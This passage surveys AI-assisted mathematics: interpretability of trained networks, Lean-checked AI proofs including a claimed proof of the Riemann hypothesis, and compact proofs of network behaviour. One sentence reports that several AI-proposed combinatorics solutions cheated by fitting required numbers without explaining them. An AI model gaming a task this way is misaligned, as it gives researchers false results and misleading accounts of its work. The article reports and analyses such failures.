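The sparse autoencoder also added nothing measurable. On the Schubert problem, Zeng and colleagues chose the best predictor of a zero constant from 1,024 autoencoder features and the best from 1,024 random combinations, and the two scored nearly the same. Both scores were high, so the activations clearly contain relevant information, but the autoencoder divided them up no better than chance. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found the same problem more widely in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.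 Autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing a model's behavior, compared with 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features.

The best evidence for interpretation comes from a controlled experiment. Zeng and colleagues trained a transformer to choose two neighboring values in a permutation so that swapping them makes a Schubert constant positive. They then asked two language-model agents to write a mathematical rule for the same choice. Both agents saw the network's answers, and one also saw how those answers changed when the researchers copied the output of a single attention head between paired examples.

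On 249 unseen pairs, the rule written from the answers alone was right on both examples in 174 pairs, and the rule written with the extra evidence was right on both in 214. Both rules succeeded on 168 of the pairs. This suggests that looking inside the network helped, but there was only one session per condition, so luck could explain some of the gap. The network was right on 248 pairs, so even the better rule missed part of what the network had learned, and neither rule was proved.

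### Would a language model have found the theorems anyway?

Zeng and colleagues also gave the five problems to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol without the PatternMiner workflow. Each model had one 15-minute attempt per problem and could run calculations but not train predictors. The models produced 66 claims, and reviewers accepted the arguments for 53. Most of the results were formulas for special families, less general than PatternMiner's theorems. Zeng and colleagues say that the comparison isn't rigorous, and the models had much less time than PatternMiner, which was used over dozens of sessions with human help.

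A fairer comparison gave two agents the same data, tools and 60 minutes to search for zeros that projection tests tend to miss. Only one had instructions to train and use a small model. Both found examples that needed four, five and six retained parts. The agent with the small model used far fewer computer queries:

| Retained parts needed | Queries with a small model | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
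| 4 | 78 | 438 |
| 5 | 784 | 7,112 |
| 6 | 2,953 | 18,591 |

The small model made the search six to nine times cheaper but did not change what the agents found. Each condition again had one session, and the researchers chose this measure after seeing early results.

Other evidence suggests that strong language models may not need a specialized network. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 open problems from the zeta map's area of mathematics. The public model GPT-6 Astra, with two hours per problem, solved none. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21, and the researchers consider 10 of these genuine. At least four of the others relied on some form of cheating, such as a rule built to match the required numbers without explaining them.

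Nobody has yet shown that interpreting a network produced a theorem that direct reasoning would have missed. The scaffolding map is the best example of a theorem that began with a network's internals, but nobody appears to have asked a language model for a new description of the zeta map without a network to interpret.

### A wrong reading can suggest a true theorem

The proof that the scaffolding map is correct for every Dyck path uses only the definitions of the two maps, so it holds even if Huang and colleagues misread their transformer. For the same reason, the theorem is not evidence that they read the network correctly.

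In a study of quivers, the network clearly did not follow the exact rule. A quiver is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Mutating it at a node adds an arrow i → k for every path i → node → k, reverses the arrows at the node, and cancels pairs of opposite arrows. For example, mutating A → B → C at B gives the cycle A → C → B → A. It is generally hard to tell whether repeated mutations can turn one quiver into another.

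In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2024), He, Jenne and colleagues trained a network to sort quivers with up to ten nodes into six classes. By grouping its internal activations, they found an exact description of one class, which they proved for quivers of every size. The network correctly classified 99.2% of quivers with 11 nodes but only 89.1% of those with 20. The researchers think it could not recognize long cycles. The network had therefore not learned the exact classification, even though studying it led to a true theorem. After circulating the manuscript, they learned that another mathematician had proved the result in 2011 in different terms.

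Even a model whose computation is fully understood can suggest a false conjecture. Two of PatternMiner's Kazhdan–Lusztig models were decision stumps, which compare one number with one threshold, so there is no doubt about what they compute. Each was right on 30 of 33 training examples, but the next pair of examples refuted the condition it suggested.

A theorem can still rule out some explanations of a network. For the swapping task, Zeng and colleagues proved that certain measurements of the candidate swaps are not enough to choose correctly, by constructing two inputs with the same measurements but different right answers. Their transformer answered both correctly, so it cannot have been using those measurements alone. This conclusion depends on the network's outputs as well as the theorem, and it doesn't identify what else the network used.

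## AI-written proofs checked by computer

People wrote most of the proofs described so far, and other people can read them. In the autumn of 2026, AI models began proving famous conjectures much faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. The best-known example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came out as 17 million lines of Lean code with no prose version. The next day, the Lean community declared full confidence in it because several programs had checked it.

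### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including the proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Its internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

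According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the papers in OpenAI's release have a complete Lean proof. In its notes on the release, OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the papers, repeats this line. Within 24 hours of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of errors, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, says these three papers had a sign error and no Lean proof. By October 10 another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

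An error in one paper can also affect others. One paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function:

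ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but the function extends naturally to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½.

These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. If Riemann was right, the error is never much more than √x. OpenAI's October release already included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For primes up to 10¹⁶, that limit is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the Riemann hypothesis.

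On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The release consisted of a four-page announcement and a Lean archive of 175,187 files. Alpöge did not publish a longer paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. He had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the argument.

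The archive also contains a proof of the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, functions related to ζ that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts review.) They had confirmed four things:

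1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is the one in the formal statement. This needs its own check because a large archive could redefine a term along the way.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean.

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in theory interfere with the result. The community therefore exported the proof as plain data and checked the exported file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The file is 61.6 gigabytes, and the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written Rust checker accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three.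 Older versions of two checkers could not process one definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying that several people, with help from AI models, had found problems in the draft. Only Alpöge's proof held up, although people could not read it.

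### What people still have to read

No Lean check covers statement fidelity, so someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it.

People usually notice mistakes that make a statement false, because a false statement has no proof. The Xena Project gives the example of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive integers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. If the formal version allows any of Lean's natural numbers, it is false, because they include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

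Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Consider Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. One can express it by saying that for every n there is a p that is bigger than n and prime. In Lean, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and":

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

Now suppose that a model writes an arrow, which means "if … then", instead of "and":

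```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

This means that for every n there is a p such that, if p is bigger than n, then p is prime. Choosing p = 0 proves it, because zero is never bigger than n and an "if … then" claim is true whenever its "if" part is false. Lean accepts this one-line proof without any error or unusual axiom, but the theorem establishes nothing about primes. The same proof would work with any property in place of "prime", even one that no number has, such as being bigger than itself.

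Some of the Lean code in OpenAI's release proves less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, not that it proved their main results. Still, the share of papers whose main result has a Lean proof is probably lower than the 42% that Leech and colleagues reported.

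The Riemann hypothesis is unproved, but David Loeffler and Michael Stoll have written a short formal statement of it for Mathlib. In their version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each clause does. The last exception covers 1, where ζ is undefined, because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition gives ζ(1) = (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ ≈ 0.577 is a constant. Loeffler's first version had no clause about 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

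The statement about Dirichlet L-functions covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Allowing a real part of exactly 0 would make the statement false. One of these functions, (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, for example at s = 2πi/log 2 ≈ 9.06i, which has real part 0.

Other theorems require much more reading:

| Formal statement | What a person has to check |
|---|---|
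| Riemann hypothesis | One sentence and Mathlib's definition of ζ |
| No zeros of ζ with real part above 7/8 | Nine lines and the same definition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification is the theorem that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification, but AI wrote most of the definitions. When Buzzard wrote about it in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the Lean statement is right.

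That evidence shows only that the definitions didn't leave a real group off the list. If one had, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and nobody could have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and covered extra groups, the claim would be weaker than intended and the proof would still succeed, as in the example about primes.

### Errors in published human proofs

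The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had formalized it in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, and evidently none was fatal, since the agents completed a proof.

Specialists already knew that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups once had a much larger gap. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part relied on an unpublished manuscript that turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 pages of new argument.

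Small mistakes are normal in proofs. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that published proofs are often incomplete and rely on readers' background knowledge. Experts who understand a proof's main idea can usually repair it, so most errors don't threaten the theorem. But this works only if enough experts are willing to read the proof carefully.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a team that finished a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability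 in support of science and civilization.

A formal proof does not always verify the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The three found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem holds if its formal statement is right, but mathematicians who study the written version could be learning an argument that nobody has checked. Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it has no written proof.

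### Can people know a theorem from a proof they cannot read?

When Duede and Davey wrote about opaque networks and proof checkers in 2024, their main example was imaginary. The Riemann proof comes close to it: an opaque model did much of the work, and several programs checked a result too long for anyone to read. Duede and Davey hold that a mathematician in this position can know the theorem a priori, which means that the justification comes from reasoning and not from observation or experiment. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

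1. A long proof can give a priori knowledge even though mathematicians have to rely on memory for the lemmas they proved earlier.
2. A computer that carries out reasoning they understand plays the same role as memory. This is what Burge said about the Four Colour Theorem.
3. A proof checker carries out such reasoning, because it applies known rules of logic no matter where the proof came from.
4. A checked proof can therefore give a priori knowledge, even if an opaque system found it and nobody can survey it.

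Mathematicians still have to look at a screen to see whether the computer accepted the proof. For Burge, this is like looking at the ink on a page, which lets people follow the reasoning but is not part of the reason to believe the theorem.

An ideal checker only applies the known rules, but a real one can have bugs. Before Lean's developers fixed the kernel bug of July 2026, people could understand every rule of Lean's logic and still be wrong to trust the program that applied them. The community guarded against such bugs by running checkers written by different people in different languages. Scientists similarly repeat measurements with different instruments, so Tymoczko could cite the Riemann checks as evidence that computer-checked theorems are experimental results.

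Duede and Davey could reply that adding a column of numbers three times also guards against mistakes but doesn't turn arithmetic into an experiment. That reply seems right. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. But people presumably rely on a computer to check that proof too, so they still have to trust some software and hardware.

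It is less clear who has this knowledge. Most mathematicians have not run a checker and have only heard that others did. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". As a methodological skeptic, he does not count himself as knowing OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. Trust in a source with an excellent record is not mathematical knowledge by Duede and Davey's own standard, and someone who has only read the Lean community's announcement seems to be relying on that kind of trust. Burge argued in 1993 that people can sometimes gain a priori knowledge by accepting what others tell them, so he would probably be more generous.

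Anyone can test the Riemann proof, so accepting it is different from trusting a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. Sutherland provides the exported file and instructions, and con-leche can check the file in under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. People who run the check and understand the checker do not have to rely on assurances from Alpöge or Claude that the proof is valid. Most people will never do this, just as most people who accept the classification of finite simple groups have not read its 15,000-page proof.

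Duede and Davey's argument therefore seems to succeed only for the formal statement, and only for a fairly small group of people. Someone who ran a checker on Axiom's proof without reading the definitions would know that a formal claim follows from the axioms, but would not yet know that the claim states the classification.

### Is a checked proof enough?

William Thurston, whose work showed that most knots are hyperbolic, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics, not when they meet a quota of theorems and proofs. He thought the dispute over the Four Colour Theorem arose because the computer's calculations didn't help people understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true.

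Thurston drew partly on his own experience. As a young mathematician he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other people then began to leave the field, because they heard he was solving everything and struggled to learn his methods from his papers. In his later work on hyperbolic geometry he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and the field grew. Publishing hundreds of AI-generated results in a day could discourage people in the same way on a much larger scale.

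In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. In their article on the Riemann proof, they go further than Thurston. According to its introduction, they define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, so AI "proofs" do not qualify.

Duede and Davey's earlier view is compatible with this in one respect, since people can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. But the new definition is hard to reconcile with how mathematicians normally use the word "proof", because they would ordinarily say that the Riemann hypothesis now has one. Thurston's version of the point seems stronger, because he could accept that the theorem is proved and still say that most of the work remains.

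Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but to prove that it always works, he had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland notes that the new proof covers the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, which is all Miller's test needs. The test is therefore now proved correct, and people can rely on that without knowing anything about Alpöge's argument. In practice this changes little, because other fast tests already exist.

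People can come to understand a checked proof by simplifying it, as happened with another AI result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". Trying all the choices takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which is over a million for n = 20. Better algorithms existed, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time of any algorithm grows exponentially with n. An OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 and supplied a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

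The Lean proof probably made it easier for people to simplify the argument. People are often reluctant to spend a week on a surprising argument that may be wrong, but in this case they knew that at least one argument for the theorem worked. It probably also helped that refuting the hypothesis meant finding an algorithm, which people can try on small examples.

The Riemann proof is taking longer to digest. On the day of the announcement, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them so far. A result about Euler's equations for fluids, which had both a readable proof and a Lean version, came first, and the Riemann proof came last.

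Work on explaining the proof began almost immediately. An independent guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), splits the argument into 14 components. In outline:

1. Methods from several areas of number theory limit how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value. The limit is close to √x and holds throughout certain long ranges of x, which can start as late as one likes.
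2. If ζ had a zero with real part above ½, the count would break this limit somewhere in such a range. So there is no such zero.
3. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part below ½ would have a partner above ½, so every remaining zero has real part exactly ½.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x constructions called theta lifts, or about a thousand for x = 1,000,000. The guide checks the rest of the argument separately in Lean by taking the first step as an assumption, so people can study the rest without first understanding the hardest step.

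On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a much shorter version of the whole proof. Artificial Wasteland gives the length of its compact edition as about 76,000 lines, over 200 times shorter than the original. Sutherland checked this version too. It uses a different release of Mathlib, and he noted that nobody had formally confirmed that all the underlying definitions are equivalent.

A group of specialists could realistically read the shorter version's 76,000 lines, though a shorter program isn't necessarily an explanation. Torres summarizes the reaction of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected it to take years to distil the proof's ideas. Aaronson wrote that on November 20, five days before the shorter version appeared.

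## Proving that an explanation of a network is correct

The theorems so far are about mathematical objects such as knots and permutations. A trained network is also a mathematical object, a fixed list of numbers with a rule for combining them, so people can prove theorems about it. Since 2024, researchers have used such proofs to test mechanistic interpretations, accounts of the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. The method works best on tiny networks whose tasks have known right answers.

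### A network that adds on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the others too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

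Nanda and colleagues studied the weights and concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle:

1. It turns each input a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k called key frequencies.
2. It combines the results for a and b into the cosine and sine for a + b, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the key frequencies.

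A cosine is never more than 1, and each term in the score reaches 1 only when c is the right answer.

The same method works by hand modulo 7. Take a = 3 and b = 6, which add up to 9, so the right answer is 2. For k = 1, the angles for a and b are about 154° and 309°. Step 2 gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22, which is the cosine for 9. Step 3 then gives these scores:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
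|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, which a tiny error could erase. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6.

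Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account:

- The matrix that converts the neurons' outputs into scores consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. What remains is less than 0.55% of its size.
- The formula in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores.
- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.
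- Removing any key frequency from the scores made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

This is unusually strong evidence for a mechanistic interpretation, but it consists of measurements of how well an approximation fits, which do not prove that the missing 5% is harmless. It also leaves some doubt about step 2, which different networks can carry out in different ways. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that other researchers named the method above the "clock" algorithm and found that some networks use a less familiar "pizza" algorithm for the same task. One network can also contain several algorithms in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

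### A dispute over permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a simple example of a group operation. A harder one is combining permutations of five items. There are 120 such permutations, so a network has to learn 14,400 products. The product xy means applying y first and then x.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks trained on this task use a more general version of the circle method. In their account, the network represents x and y as matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for doing xy and then undoing z. With ordinary permutation matrices, the trace is the number of items that end up where they started. The right answer leaves all five items in place and scores 5, while a wrong answer scores at most 3.

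In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and described how it finds the answer by elimination. Each neuron is associated with a set of permutations called a coset, for example all those that send item 1 to item 2. If the product is in the set, the neuron does not fire. If not, the neuron can fire, which lowers the scores of the candidates in the set relative to the others. With enough neurons, every candidate except the right answer has its score lowered in this way.

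Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing parts of the network and observing the effect on its accuracy. The results fitted their account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't be using the coset algorithm, because 53 is prime and the group therefore has no useful cosets. The results were nearly the same:

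| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the activation function with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

So these experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results were only weak evidence for it. The last row has a simple explanation without cosets. The networks use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2, and the u/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Switching to |u| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which leaves the ranking of the answers almost unchanged.

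### A third account

Wu and colleagues proposed another algorithm. In its simplest form, the network assigns a number to each item. Suppose three items have the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Let x swap the first two items and y swap the last two. A candidate z is the right answer exactly when doing z and then undoing x has the same effect as y.

Under y, items 1, 2 and 3 go to items with the numbers 1, 4 and 2. Applying the candidate that leaves every item in place and then undoing x gives 2, 1 and 4. Wherever a candidate's number is larger than the one for y, it loses the difference. This candidate loses 2 − 1 = 1 point for item 1, nothing for item 2, and 4 − 2 = 2 points for item 3, so its score is −3. The right answer gives 1, 4 and 2 and loses nothing. Any wrong candidate has the same numbers in a different order, so at least one is too large and its score is below zero. This proves that the algorithm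 always ranks the right answer first.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn one representation by four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by the number of neurons each representation needs. The more common one needs at least 25 for five items, because each neuron handles one combination of where an item starts and where it ends up. The rarer one needs at least 100.

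For a single neuron, the new account is equivalent to combining what the two earlier groups had observed about the weights. It also explains how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues explained when a neuron outputs zero, but not how large its output is otherwise. Many networks would fit their description, including some that give wrong answers.

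### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method turns an explanation into a program called a verifier. Given the network's weights, the verifier returns a number guaranteed to be no higher than the network's true accuracy. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, though a bad explanation can make the number low.

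Two verifiers need no explanation. One always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on the accuracy but a useless one. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most calculation. A good explanation should let a verifier prove a high accuracy with much less calculation. The proof consists of a general argument, supplied by people, that the verifier never overstates the accuracy, and a record of the verifier's calculation. It is compact if the calculation is short.

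Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. The explanation is that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to.

The researchers wrote 102 verifiers that use this explanation to different degrees. Because of a property of the architecture, one of them can show that the network is right on a sequence by checking only related sequences that contain at most three different numbers. This made the calculation about four million times shorter and still proved an accuracy of 95.3%. To shorten it further, the researchers replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for the resulting error.

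| Verifier | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Checks combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplifies them further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

(The direct path lets the last number in the sequence affect the answer without going through attention.)

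The last two simplifications save little computation, partly because the researchers did not find a way to check the copying step with much less of it. In larger networks, the computation needed would grow more slowly for the simplified parts, but not for the verifier as a whole. Gross and colleagues also found that the same verifier tended to prove a higher accuracy for networks whose attention was closer to the simplified version. A better explanation thus gave a better bound even when the proofs were about equally long. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks, trained on sequences of other lengths.

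### Small errors add up

No explanation matches a trained network exactly, and a proof has to allow for the worst that the leftover errors could do. For example, 10,000 errors of either +0.01 or −0.01 usually add up to around 1 in size if their signs are random, but to 100 if all the signs agree. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show why the signs don't agree.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer network. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well. But when they approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. In another case, a cruder limit on the remaining errors in the direct path reduced the proved accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

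They call these compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs for deeper networks will be much harder, because the errors from each layer feed into the next.

### Results for the permutation networks

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a verifier with four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
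2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has in the idealized network.
3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealized network and the differences between the two networks could reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer. In their account, the lead is the same for every pair, so the verifier needs to run the idealized network only once.

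They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. They also wrote a verifier for the coset account, but it proved nothing about any of the networks. They reported none for the account of Chughtai and colleagues, which does not explain the ReLU step.

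Their own verifier proved an average accuracy of only 50.4%, because it returned nearly 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. The researchers examined the failures and found that 45 networks did not follow their explanation. In some, the numbers assigned to the items differed between neurons, and in others, some of the necessary combinations were missing. The average proved accuracy for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%.

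All 100 networks had the features that the two earlier groups had described, so looking only for those features would not have revealed a difference between them. Wu and colleagues tried to prove bounds for all the networks and failed, which showed them that they understood only about half.

The times do not include finding the explanation. For each network, the researchers assigned neurons to roles several times and kept the assignment that gave the best bound. Trying all 14,400 pairs is simpler for anyone who only wants to know how accurate one of these networks is.

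### Larger networks

Compact proofs of overall accuracy have so far covered mainly one-layer networks that do simple mathematical tasks. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues showed how ReLU neurons can do modular addition by approximating an integral, and used this to bound a network's error, according to Wu and colleagues. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the compact-proof method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, but this doesn't show that the method works on larger networks.

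Researchers have proved claims about larger networks by making the claims much narrower. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early language model with roughly 120 million weights. Somani first tried to find the small part of the network that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The best candidate, with 17 connections, was wrong on 1 of 512 new prompts. In a similar task with brackets, the only part that made no mistakes included all 144 of the network's attention heads.

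Somani therefore changed the network. He removed a type of operation that is hard to analyze, replaced an attention head with a short readable program, and adjusted only the weights attached to such programs. The changed network contains a path with three connections that provably produces the right quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list. The check, which took 67 seconds, also proved that each connection is necessary for some prompts and that small disturbances near the end of the path can't change which mark it produces.

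The proof is about the rebuilt network, and Somani does not claim that the original network worked this way. The rebuilt network also has a backup path. It still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two heads he had originally selected were switched off. An exact proof about one path can therefore leave out another that does nearly the same job. He also found an input outside the list for which the verified path gives the wrong answer.

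Other methods prove claims about small regions around particular inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study five language models, the largest with more than two billion weights. They prove limits, one layer at a time, on how far a simplified stand-in for the layer, such as a sparse autoencoder, can differ from it. The differences were large, especially in later layers, and the regions are still too small to connect the layers into a proof about a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an exact check for a network's first layer that tests every corner of a box. The number of corners doubles with each dimension, and the method stops at 16 dimensions, or 65,536 corners. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about parts of image-recognition networks.

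### Heuristic arguments

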